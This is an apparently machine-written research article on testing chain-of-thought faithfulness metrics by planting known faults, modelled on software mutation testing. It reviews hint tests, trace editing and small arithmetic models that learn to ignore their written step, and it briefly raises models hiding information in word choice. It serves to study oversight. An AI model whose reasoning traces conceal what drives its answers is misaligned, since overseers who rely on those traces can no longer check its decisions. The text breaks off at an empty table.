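# Validating reasoning-faithfulness metrics with planted faults of known effect

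## Background: reasoning traces, faithfulness metrics and mutation testing

A large language model can write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers a question. These steps often improve the answer, and developers now train "reasoning models" to produce long traces. A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and a faithfulness metric scores traces for this property. Researchers have proposed many such metrics, but they often give conflicting scores, and it is hard to tell which ones work. One way to test a metric, borrowed from software engineering, is to plant a known fault in a model and see whether the metric responds.

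People care about faithfulness mainly because they want to use traces for oversight. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the hope that a human overseer who can see the reasoning might catch flawed logic, bias or deceptive intent before harm occurs. Such oversight can fail if something sways the answer without appearing in the trace. How complete the trace has to be is open to dispute. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compares the trace to a scratchpad that a model uses for memory and planning. It suggests that full faithfulness is a higher bar than most safety analyses need.

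You can't tell whether a trace is faithful by reading it carefully. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two properties that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it matches what the model did. They give the example of a judge who sees a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Giving the judge a convincing explanation that is unrelated to how the system reached its prediction may be worse than giving none.

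In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) gave a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, an algebra problem, and it wrongly answered E. They then gave it the same problem with a hint pointing to the correct option, B. The model wrote a tidy derivation of B that never mentioned the hint, so a reader could not tell from that trace alone that the hint had influenced the answer.

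### How the metrics work

The best-known metrics measure whether the answer changes when the trace is edited. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes four tests of this kind, devised mostly at the AI company Anthropic. The tests are still in use, but the paper's main model, which had 175 billion parameters, is long out of date, so its scores are only of historical interest.

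The simplest test cuts the reasoning trace short. The experimenter keeps only the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and asks the model for an answer each time. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the remaining sentences did not change it. Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the early answer matched the final one against the portion of the trace they had kept, and used the area above that curve as the score. A score of zero means the trace made no difference. The score was 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and 0.02 on ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions.

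The model got 96% of the ARC Easy questions right both with and without a trace, so the 0.02 does not establish that its reasoning was unfaithful. A model that can answer without a trace may still write down the reasons it used, and Lanham and colleagues grant that reasoning written after the conclusion is settled can be faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that tests of this kind assume the model needs its trace. When it doesn't, the test cannot distinguish a model that ignores its reasoning from one that uses it but could have answered correctly without it.

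Inserting a mistake is a more forceful version of the same idea. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplies the two and gets 7.2%. The experimenters changed 24% to 20% in one sentence of the trace and let the model continue. It computed 6%, which was not among the choices, and settled on 4.67%. The mistake changed the answer, so on this problem the model was using what it had written. If it had still answered 7.2%, the test would have counted as evidence against the trace's faithfulness.

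Paraphrasing addresses a different worry, that a model might hide information in its choice of words or punctuation. A second model rewords the opening of the trace without seeing the question, and the first model continues from there. In this test, a changed answer rather than an unchanged one is the bad sign, because the rewording kept the meaning the same. Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrasing hardly changed accuracy.

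Their last test replaced the whole trace with filler, a string of dots, to see whether the extra text simply gives the model more computation, which it could then use for reasoning it never states. The dots did not improve accuracy. A later paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), replaces a single trace with three dots and calls the trace unfaithful if the answer stays the same. "The filler test" can therefore mean either a measurement of a model's accuracy over a whole benchmark or a yes-or-no verdict on one trace.

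Deleting steps one at a time gives a finer score. Angdembay and colleagues write out the version in a widely used benchmark. For a trace with T steps and a final answer a,

score = (1/T) × Σ | P(a given the full trace) − P(a given the trace without step i) |

where the sum runs over every step i. Suppose a trace has four steps and the model gives its answer a probability of 0.90. Deleting each step in turn brings that to 0.88, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.86. The changes are 0.02, 0.40, 0 and 0.04, and the score is their mean, 0.115. One step did nearly all the work in this invented example, and the average hides it.

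This problem is worse in real traces. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models often recover the right answer after losing an important step, because other steps contain the same information. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may also repeat a deleted sentence when it continues, so they let it continue many times and count how many attempts it takes before the content is gone. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning models tend to settle on an answer abruptly, often in a single step, and then keep writing steps that leave its probability unchanged. Many such steps would pull the average towards zero even if every earlier step mattered.

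Editing a trace can also change a model's answer when the model does not rely on the reasoning in it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, note that a trace cut off mid-thought is unlike anything the model normally sees, and that its answer may shift because the text is strange. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) points out that many traces end with a line such as "The answer is 42", which the model could copy. The paper tests this on grade-school mathematics problems by removing that line. In a second experiment, it changes only the stated answer and leaves every intermediate step correct. A model that follows the altered line is copying, but a test that corrupts the end of a trace would count this as reliance on reasoning.

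A second family of metrics changes the question instead of the trace. In the hint test, which Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023, the experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint towards an option the model didn't choose. The hint might be a user's remark ("I think the answer is (X)") or a snippet of grading code that appears to have leaked into the prompt. If the answer changes to the hinted option, the hint very probably had an effect, and a faithful trace should acknowledge it. Young ran the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Among cases where the answer changed to the hinted option, the share in which the trace acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

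Measured faithfulness depends on the classifier used to decide whether a trace admits using a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three classifiers on the same 10,276 traces. A list of 38 text patterns found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of them, the same patterns backed up by a panel of three language models found one in 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 alone found one in 69.7%. Most of the disagreement came from traces that mention a hint without clearly depending on it. When the hint was a user's opinion, the patterns and panel together found an acknowledgment in 97.3% of traces, while Claude Sonnet 4 found one in 53.9%.

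Even with a perfect reader, the hint test is open to objections. Parcalabescu and Frank doubt that models always recognise the hint as an influence, and a model can hardly report what it doesn't recognise. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a trace can leave out a hint and still be faithful, just as a summary can be incomplete without being false.

Parcalabescu and Frank proposed CC-SHAP, a metric that edits neither the trace nor the question's meaning. It measures how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then scores how well the two sets of contributions agree. Each contribution is a Shapley value. To compute it, one hides various subsets of the other words, records how much the word's presence changes the output's probability each time, and takes a weighted average of the changes. The number of subsets doubles with every extra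 word, so in practice one samples them. If the answer depended mainly on "suggested by the user" while the explanation depended mainly on the numbers in the problem, the score drops.

The remaining approach is to ask another model to judge the trace. Angdembay and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the question, the options and the full trace, but not the correct answer, and had it return an unfaithfulness score from 0 to 100. The method is cheap and needs no access to the model under examination. However, the judge sees only the text that a human reader would see, so it has the same difficulty telling whether the trace is faithful.

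### Nothing to check a score against

Suppose a trace scores low on step deletion, passes the hint test, and gets 40 out of 100 from a judge model. Normally one would settle the disagreement by checking whether the trace is in fact faithful. But the internal reasoning path is unobservable, so no direct ground truth exists, as Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *FaithCoT-Bench*, the benchmark behind the step-deletion formula above. Lanham and colleagues had already listed this as a key limitation of their own tests. Without ground truth, they could not say whether a trace was faithful or how much weight each test deserved relative to the others. Three years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

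Shen and colleagues had two experts label more than 1,000 traces for observable signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps, and resolve their disagreements by discussion. Shen and colleagues describe these signs as practical substitutes for the hidden reasoning. Agreement was high, with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, between 81.0 and 97.2 out of 100. This shows that the experts applied the same criteria, but not that the criteria identify what happened inside the model. Jacovi and Goldberg had argued years earlier that people cannot supply such labels at all, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation.

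Another substitute is to check one metric against another. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested whether its new metrics would rank two models in the order expected from how openly they verbalized what influenced them. Every metric distinguished the two models, but one ranked them in the opposite order. This check is useful, but only as reliable as the verbalization labels, which come from the kind of classifier that Young found to be so unstable. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that repeated the hint test on thirty models in 2026, had the same problem. Two judge models gave clearly different readings of the same DeepSeek-R1 traces, and the group concedes that without true labels nobody can say which judge is right.

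Parcalabescu and Frank, the most sceptical, conclude that all the existing tests, including their own, measure self-consistency, which is whether a model's outputs fit together. A faithful model should be consistent, but a model could also produce its answers and its explanations by different internal processes and still have them agree. I don't expect any amount of comparing outputs to rule that out.

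### Mutation testing

Software engineers face a version of this problem when all their tests pass, because the program may be correct or the tests may be too weak to find its bugs. An early response was fault seeding, also called bebugging, which the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg described around 1970. Someone secretly adds bugs to a program, and a tester then searches it for bugs. If the tester finds 15 of 20 planted bugs and 30 genuine ones, those 30 are probably about three quarters of the genuine bugs, which leaves about 10 undiscovered. This estimate is reasonable only if planted bugs are as hard to find as genuine ones. Weinberg took the idea from an air-defence system that put artificial aircraft on radar screens to keep operators alert, and he admitted that bugs are harder to imitate than aircraft.

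Mutation testing made planting faults systematic. Richard Lipton proposed it as a student in 1971 and published it with Richard DeMillo and Frederick Sayward in 1978. The tester takes a working program and applies a fixed set of rules, each of which makes one small change, such as swapping an operator, altering a constant or deleting a statement. The tester then runs the test suite on each changed copy, called a mutant. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test gives a different result on it than on the original program.

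*Lecture 2*, from a course on software testing, uses a function that returns the smaller of two numbers:

```
int min(int a, int b) {
    if (a < b) return a;
    return b;
}
```

Changing `a < b` to `a > b` in `min(a, b)` makes the function return the larger number. A test that checks whether `min(1, 2)` returns 1 will then fail, which kills the mutant. But no input can expose a change from `a < b` to `a <= b`, because the two versions return different arguments only when a equals b, and then both arguments have the same value. Testers call such a copy an equivalent mutant, and identifying and removing them is a considerable nuisance in practice.

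To kill a mutant, a test must reach the changed code, the change must infect the program's state, and the wrong state must propagate to an output that the test checks. Every call to min reaches the comparison. With `a > b`, the input (5, 5) doesn't infect the state, since 5 is neither less than nor greater than 5. The input (1, 2) does infect it by sending the program down the wrong branch, and the error propagates as a returned 2. A test that calls min(1, 2) without checking the result would still miss the error. With `a <= b`, the wrong state never propagates. The input (5, 5) sends the mutant down a different branch from the original, but both branches return 5.

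The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills, ideally after removing the equivalent ones. A third mutant from the same lecture deletes the comparison and always returns b. A suite whose only test is min(2, 1) kills `a > b`, but the always-b mutant correctly returns 1 and survives. The raw score is one in three, or one in two without the equivalent mutant. Replacing the test with min(1, 2) kills both of the killable mutants. The original program passed the first suite, but the mutation score exposed a gap in it.

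Two assumptions connect these toy changes to real bugs. The competent programmer hypothesis is that real programs are nearly right, so real faults resemble small departures from correct behaviour. The coupling effect is that tests which catch simple faults will also catch most complex faults built from them. Neither assumption is obvious, and the coupling effect has to be tested by experiment.

### From programs to models

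Mutation testing can be applied to faithfulness metrics by treating the language model as the program and the metric as the test suite. A mutant is a model with a planted fault, which is a deliberate change to the model, its training data or its prompt that should make its traces unfaithful in a known way. For instance, one might train a model to choose its answers by a rule that its traces never mention.

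| Mutation testing | Testing a faithfulness metric |
|---|---|
| Program | Language model |
| Test suite | Faithfulness metric |
| Mutant | Model with a planted fault |
| Killed mutant | Planted fault that the metric detects |
| Equivalent mutant | Planted fault that left the traces as faithful as before |
| Original program | Matched model without the fault |

Planting a fault is useful because, if the planting works, the experimenter knows at least one fact about the model's true computation in advance, without having to infer it, and can check a metric's score against that fact.

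Many faithfulness metrics already use mutation. Deleting a step from a trace is like deleting a statement from a program, and inserting a mistake is like changing a constant. Testing these metrics with planted faults therefore involves mutation at two levels. At the inner level, the experimenter computes the metric by altering a trace and recording whether the answer changes. At the outer level, the experimenter also alters the model and records how the metric's score changes. Suppose someone trains a model to ignore its trace and then runs the truncation test on it. The training is the outer mutation, and each shortened trace is an inner one. If the answer never changes, every shortened trace is a surviving mutant at the inner level, but the test succeeds at the outer level because the metric correctly shows that the trace had no effect.

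The inner level also has equivalent mutants, such as the deletion of a step that another step repeats. Lanham and colleagues judged that their procedure for inserting mistakes produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the edits may have given the model nothing to react to. A metric can therefore miss a planted fault, or raise a false alarm, because its own edits were ineffective.

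The analogy is looser than the table suggests in two ways. A software test passes or fails, while a faithfulness metric usually returns a number. That number also shifts with the sampled trace, the wording of the prompt and the choice of judge, whereas min(1, 2) returns the same thing every time. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for graded scores because they expect that no explanation will ever be perfectly faithful, and Zaman and Srivastava's experiments used graded versions of the yes-or-no tests of Lanham and colleagues. But we can't count a score of 0.3 on a faulty model as a kill until we know what sound models score and how much their scores vary.

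The more awkward difference is that mutation testing starts from a program that passes its tests and that the tester assumes is correct. Nobody can certify a language model in the same way. Shen and colleagues collected ordinary, unaltered traces, and annotators marked more than 300 of them as unfaithful. If a metric flags an unaltered model, it may be wrong, or it may have detected real unfaithfulness. A metric that flagged every trace would also kill every mutant and earn a perfect mutation score. Experimenters therefore need controls, which are models or traces that match the faulty ones as closely as possible except for the planted fault. A control can be unfaithful in other ways, because the experimenter is testing whether the metric responds to the planted fault.

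## Defining the fault and setting its size in a small trained model

An experimenter who plants unfaithfulness in a model has to define it, because researchers use the word for at least three different faults, and a trace can have one without the others. A metric built to detect one fault may correctly ignore the rest. Unless the experimenter specifies which fault was planted, readers can't tell whether a metric that missed it is bad or was built for a different fault.

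### Three faults with one name

One fault is inconsistency, where the steps don't agree with the answer. A careful reader can find this fault in the text alone. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly works out the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 and later adds the correct length, 13, to the other two sides. The final answer is right, but following the written steps exactly would give a different one, so the model did some of the work outside the trace.

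Non-dependence is a fault in which the model would have given the same answer whatever its reasoning steps had been. Readers cannot find it by reading the trace, because the steps themselves may be flawless. Tests that edit the trace, such as truncation and mistake insertion, are meant to detect it.

The third fault is omission, where the trace leaves out something that influenced the answer. Barez and colleagues imagine asking a model for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, which is 30 cm, and adding the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt. The model may copy that line into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning the hint. Although the trace omits the source of the number, its last step agrees with the answer, and changing the 32 in that step may well change the answer.

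Barez and colleagues use this example to illustrate a conclusion that doesn't causally depend on the reasoning, since the written steps were not the real reason for the answer. The word "causal" doesn't help distinguish these faults. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) use "causality" for whether each step follows logically from the ones before it, which is a matter of consistency. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) calls reasoning unfaithful when the model depends on earlier steps more than their meaning would support, whereas under the usual definition the fault is too little dependence.

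Some of this becomes clearer in symbols. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* writes P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer, and asks for three properties:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. Someone who knows the trace has little uncertainty left about the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. For someone who already knows the trace, the prompt carries almost no further information about the answer.
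- Necessity: changing C changes A.

None of these properties implies another. Suppose a model computes every answer directly from the prompt and also writes out correct steps every time. The trace is sufficient because it determines the answer, and complete because the prompt adds no further information about the answer. But the trace isn't necessary, because the model never used it and changing it would not change the answer. One can check sufficiency and completeness by observing the model, but checking necessity requires an experiment.

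### Does leaving out a hint count?

People disagree most about omission. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a later paper by Zaman and Srivastava, argues that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, does many things in parallel, while a trace is a single sequence of words, so it may leave out the hint simply because it condenses the computation.

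The paper tests this on three sets of questions that take several facts to answer. It uses three hints: a remark that a Stanford professor favours an option, a piece of XML metadata containing an answer, and black squares that mark the right option in worked examples and the suggested option in the question. When a small model switched to the hinted answer, the hint test classified roughly 80% or more of the traces as unfaithful, and nearly all of them under the metadata and black-square hints.

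The paper then applied other metrics to the same traces that the hint test had classed as unfaithful. For Llama-3.2-3B, up to about 60% of them were faithful by the three-dots test. Another test trains the model to unlearn one reasoning step and checks whether the answer it gives without a trace changes. By that test, at least half of the Llama-3.2-3B traces that could be evaluated contained a faithful step. This disagreement alone doesn't make the hint test wrong, because the metrics test for different faults.

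A more direct argument comes from a measure called faithful@k. If a trace leaves out a hint merely because it is short of space, then other traces for the same question should sometimes mention it. The experimenter draws 128 traces per question and keeps the n whose answer switches to the hinted option. If c of those acknowledge the hint, then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over questions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the chance that at least one of k traces acknowledges the hint. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-square hints, extra traces made little difference to the small models. Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, improved under all three hints, though most under the professor's.

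These results are weaker evidence than they look. If 10 of 100 traces acknowledge a hint, faithful@1 is 0.10 but faithful@16 is 0.84. A model that acknowledges the hint in one trace in ten therefore scores well on faithful@16, although someone overseeing it normally reads only one trace. The paper responds to the objection of cherry-picking by arguing that if acknowledgements were random, the curves would rise similarly for every hint. But a hint that the model almost never mentions would give a flat curve even if acknowledgements were random.

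The judge model that decides whether a trace acknowledges the hint also makes errors. Against human labels, only 36% of its positive verdicts were right, and it flagged 11% of the traces that did not acknowledge the hint. If those errors were independent from trace to trace, they alone would push faithful@16 to about 0.84. The paper's three-dots and unlearning tests gave nearly the same results when repeated on traces that never mention the hint in any wording, but that check did not cover faithful@k.

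The paper's mediation analysis is better evidence. It splits the effect of a hint into a part that goes directly to the answer and a part that goes through the trace. Write p(question, trace) for the average probability of the hinted option:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original trace) − p(original question, original trace)

indirect effect = p(original question, hinted trace) − p(original question, original trace)

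The "hinted trace" is a trace the model wrote after seeing the hint, without mentioning it. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter pastes that trace under the question with the hint removed. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so these traces carried some of the hint's influence. The direct effect was usually larger for the metadata hint, which gives an answer away.

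In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. It wrote that mercury's high viscosity would hold the coin back, and answered no. After a professor's hint, it wrote that mercury has very low viscosity and that the flowing metal would carry the coin, and answered yes. The second trace never mentioned the professor, but a reader could predict the answer from it, so it may be complete by the information-flow definition. In the motivating example in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, by contrast, the hint changes the answer while the trace stays almost the same. The hint test scores both cases the same, even though the hint's influence passes through the trace in the first and bypasses it in the second.

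*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests why a model might not mention a hint. Statements in a trace generally help the model reach the answer, and mentioning the hint may not.

The case for counting omissions anyway is strong. Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors, though they accept that a trace need not record every computation. The hint test only looks at cases where the hint changed the answer, so the hint is causally important by construction, and it's hard to defend a summary that leaves it out.

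Barez and colleagues also reply to Zaman and Srivastava that hint tests may overstate the problem, but that any notable degree of unfaithfulness remains dangerous. This argument is about the stakes and doesn't settle what "unfaithfulness" should mean. Their survey gives some idea of the stakes. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that use reasoning traces, and 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the trace being a true account of the model's computation. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

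Reasoning traces also omit influences when no hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. Each trace may look faithful on its own, but together they suggest that something neither trace mentions is pushing the model towards one answer.

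An experimenter can plant omissions without settling this argument, because omission is a real fault under either name and can be labeled as omission. It would be a mistake, though, to mark down the mistake-insertion test for missing a planted omission like the one about the coin. That answer may depend on the steps, and if it does, the test should pass it.

### A model small enough to define the fault exactly

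Non-dependence can be defined exactly if the task is simple enough. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers from scratch on nothing but short chains of arithmetic such as

2×9−19 → 18−19 → 96

The first expression, e1, is the prompt. The second, e2, is the reasoning trace, which here has a single step. The last number, e3, is the answer. All arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap around after 96 and −1 becomes 96. Each of the three numbers in the prompt is drawn at random from 0 to 96, and the second operator is a plus or a minus. The standard model has three layers and takes about 50 minutes to train on two million chains with one graphics processor.

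The experimenters then corrupted some of the chains but left the answers unchanged. With probability ε1, the prompt noise, they replaced one of the two multiplied numbers in the prompt with a random one. With probability ε2, the step noise, they replaced the first number of the reasoning step. Step noise might turn the chain above into 2×9−19 → 40−19 → 96, where only the prompt still gives the right answer. Prompt noise might turn it into 2×30−19 → 18−19 → 96, where only the step does. By setting the two rates, the experimenters control whether the prompt or the step predicts the answer more reliably.

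Let f2 be the rule that correctly works out the reasoning step, and f the rule that correctly works out the whole prompt. Wang and colleagues define two extreme ways of producing the answer:

stepwise reasoning: answer(e1, e2) = f2(e2) for every e1 and e2

skip-step reasoning: answer(e1, e2) = f(e1) for every e1 and e2

The words "for every" matter because they include pairs that contradict each other. On the original chain, both kinds of model answer 96, so their answers can't distinguish them. If we replace 18 with 40 in the step, a stepwise model computes 40−19 and answers 21, while a skip-step model computes 2×9−19 and still answers 96. Under this definition, a perfectly faithful model reasons stepwise and always writes the correct step.

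Zhong (2026) explains in *emergent reasoning* why checking for consistency cannot replace this experiment. A model trained only on correct chains could predict the answer from the prompt alone, from the step alone, or from both. In all three cases, it would have perfect accuracy and perfectly consistent traces.

### Measuring consistency and dependence

Wang and colleagues measure both properties, on 1,000 test prompts at a time. To measure consistency, they compare the model's step and answer with the correct ones and call the chain faithful only if both match. Taken alone, this test is too strict. If a model writes 2×9−19 → 17−19 → 95, the test counts the chain as unfaithful, even though the model multiplied wrongly and then correctly worked out its answer from the wrong step.

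Their main consistency metric, the reasoning inconsistency ratio, avoids the problem:

RIR₁ = (chains with a wrong step and a right answer) / (chains with a wrong step)

A stepwise model that gets the first number of the step wrong also gets the answer wrong, so it scores 0. A skip-step model usually recovers the right answer from the prompt, so it scores close to 1. A second version, RIR₂, divides by the number of right answers instead.

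For dependence, they let the model write its own step and record its most probable answer. They then replace the first number in the step with one drawn at random from 0 to 96 and record the most probable answer again. The interventional non-flip rate, or INR, is the share of prompts where the two answers are the same:

INR = (1/n) × Σ [top answer with the model's own step = top answer with the altered step]

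The bracket equals 1 if the equality holds and 0 otherwise. A high INR means the step hardly matters. A companion metric, interventional distribution sensitivity (IDS), uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far the change shifts the full probability distribution over answers. A high IDS means the step matters a lot.

### When the small models skip the step

With no noise, both routes give perfect predictions, so accuracy doesn't favor either one. Both unfaithfulness metrics were still close to zero. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, a tendency of training to find the simpler of two rules that work equally well. The simpler rule here is to compute 18−19, which takes one operation instead of the two needed for 2×9−19.

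They then trained models at four levels of prompt noise, from 0.01 to 0.5, and eight levels of step noise, from 0.001 to 0.9. At each level of prompt noise, both metrics stayed flat and near zero until step noise reached a threshold, then rose steeply. The threshold was higher than the prompt noise, at least when noise was low, so models kept using the step even when it was a slightly worse guide than the prompt.

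Two further experiments support the simplicity explanation. In one, the prompt had three operations instead of two, and models began to skip only at higher levels of step noise. The experimenters also changed the modulus from 97 to 29, so the extra operation was not the only difference.

In the other, they trained on noise-free chains with the prompt and the step swapped, as in 18−19 → 2×9−19 → 96. The model still relied on the simpler expression, with an IDS of 24.7 before the swap and 26.0 after it. But RIR₁, the consistency metric, went from one end of its scale to the other, from 0 to 1.00, because the simpler expression was now the prompt and relying on it counted as skipping the step.

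RIR₂ went from 0 to 0.99, probably because it counts valid steps as wrong when they differ from the reference. There are 96 pairs of numbers whose product is 18 modulo 97. A model that has to write such a pair will match the reference about one time in 96, so around 99% of valid steps would count as wrong.

The way a model reasons also changes during training. With prompt noise of 0.01 and step noise of 0.1, Wang and colleagues found four phases. The model first learns where the operators and arrows go, within about 1,000 training steps. It then reasons stepwise and gets about 90% of answers right, which is as well as it can do when a tenth of the steps are corrupt. Next comes a mixed phase. If the prompt and the step lead to the same answer, the model gives it. If they conflict, the model spreads its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers. Finally it switches to skip-step reasoning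 and accuracy climbs to about 99%. Other noise settings stopped earlier:

| Prompt noise ε1 | Step noise ε2 | Mode after 62,500 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | Skip-step |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Mixed |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | Stepwise |

INR is hard to interpret in the mixed phase. When the experimenter alters a step, it conflicts with the prompt, and the model's top answer becomes close to arbitrary. That answer will rarely match the original, so INR should be low, as it is for a stepwise model. A low INR therefore shows that the step has some effect on the answer, but not that the model follows the step.

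The mixed phase is also not the best response to the data. With both noise rates at 0.1, a conflict usually means exactly one of the two expressions is corrupt. By a rough calculation, the optimal distribution puts about 47% on each of the two candidate answers and spreads the remainder over the other answers. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report that the equal-noise model never reached the optimal distribution, and they suspect it got stuck.

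Wang and colleagues also looked inside the network for signs that it compares the prompt with the reasoning step. They gave it matching and conflicting chains and measured how much its last-layer activations differed between the two at the position where it produces the answer. They did the same for its attention scores, which govern how much each position draws on the others. Both differences rose sharply as the model entered the mixed phase and fell as it left. The researchers interpret this as a form of self-verification. That fits the behaviour, but the evidence is a correlation. Showing that these internal differences cause the uncertainty would require removing them and checking whether the uncertainty goes away.

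The same phases appear with moduli of 83 and 97, and with brackets added to the prompt. A five-layer model at modulus 97 went quickly through the early phases and was skipping the step by somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000 training steps, with no visible period of uncertainty. When the experimenters made the task harder by raising the modulus to 113, the intermediate phase returned.

One extension, meant to imitate hints and other shortcuts, is less convincing. Wang and colleagues switched to chains of the form (a−b)×c → d×c → o, modulo 38, and selected prompts where c is 0, 2 or 19. They argue that these values let a model guess the answer without the step. RIR₁ was higher and IDS lower on those prompts than on the full test set, from which they conclude that the model relies more on skipping.

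But if c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever d is, so altering the step cannot change the answer even in a perfectly stepwise model. If c is 19, half of all replacements for d leave the answer unchanged, and if c is 2, one in 19 does. Averaged over the three values, a perfectly stepwise model would have an INR of about 0.52. The same effect raises RIR₁ and lowers IDS. Many of these edits are equivalent mutants at the inner level. The model may also have been taking shortcuts, but these metrics can't distinguish shortcuts from equivalent mutants without a stepwise baseline for the same prompts.

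The study covers only tiny models, one reasoning step and ordinary next-word training. Zhong suggests that clean reasoning traces may turn pattern-matching models into models that really use their steps, but notes that this hypothesis is still untested beyond the group's own synthetic experiments. These limits matter less for validating metrics, because the set-up gives "skips the step" an exact meaning and lets an experimenter produce models that do it.

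### Why the noise setting is not the size of the fault

The results show that step noise alone doesn't determine the size of the fault, so 0.1 can't be treated as a small fault and 0.5 as a large one. Below the threshold, raising the noise plants no fault, and anyone planting faults, by any method, has to check for this. Above the threshold, the same noise can produce very different models. At prompt noise of 0.01 and step noise of 0.1, an early checkpoint reasons stepwise and a late one skips the step. The outcome also depends on depth. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on different random samples from the same distribution could end in different phases.

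Noise is a property of the training data. The size of the fault is a property of the finished model, namely how often it ignores its step. Call that share m. Suppose, as an invented illustration, that a model skips the step on a fixed share m of prompts and reasons stepwise on the others. On a prompt where it skips, altering the step never changes the answer. On a prompt where it reasons stepwise, the answer stays the same only if the random replacement happens to equal the original number, which has a chance of 1 in 97. So

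expected INR = m × 1 + (1 − m) × 1/97 = m + (1 − m)/97

At m = 0.3 this is 0.3 + 0.7/97 = 0.307. A perfectly stepwise model scores 0.010 rather than 0, and a model that always skips scores 1. With 1,000 prompts, a reading of 0.307 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.03.

The derivation depends on m being a share of prompts, because INR uses only the top answer. If a model instead put 30% of its probability on the skip-step answer and 70% on the stepwise answer for every prompt, the stepwise answer would always be the top answer and INR would be 0.010. With 60% on the skip-step answer and 40% on the stepwise answer, INR would jump to 1. IDS would change gradually, because it compares whole distributions.

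An experimenter could build such a model without any delicate training. Take one network that reasons stepwise and one that skips the step, and send a fixed, randomly chosen share m of prompts to the second. Each prompt must go to the same network before and after the step is altered. Since the experimenter chose m, it is known without relying on INR or any other metric. The formula then serves as a check that the set-up works, and the experimenter can run the metric that actually needs testing at several values of m. The last two columns here are made up:

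| Share of prompts skipped, m | Expected INR | Metric A (invented) | Metric B (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.307 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Both metrics separate a sound model from one that always skips its reasoning, and an experiment with only those two models would rate A slightly higher because its gap is wider. The full curve favors B. Metric A barely moves until the model ignores its reasoning on between a third and a half of prompts. Metric B starts at 0.20 on a sound model, which would look like a false alarm without the curve, and then rises steadily. A score of 0.41 on B corresponds to m = 0.3, while a score of 0.06 on A could correspond to almost any m up to 0.3.

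Mittal and Arike measured a curve of this kind, but for omitted steps rather than non-dependence. They took 450 mathematics solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, and deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps. Three judge models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, all now well behind the leading models) rated each solution's completeness from 0 to 4. The average rating stayed around 3 even when 70% of the middle steps were missing.

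The judges behaved much like metric A, though the scale is less exact than m. Some mathematical steps are dispensable, so deleting half of them may not remove half of the reasoning. In addition, the reference ratings came from GPT-4.1, one of the three judges, which was given the full solution and the deleted steps to produce them.

### Writing the fault down

An experimenter should be able to state four things before running a metric: which sense of unfaithfulness the fault belongs to, the mechanism that produces it, how large it is, and what the metric ought to read if it works. For the invented model at m = 0.3, the specification might be:

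| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
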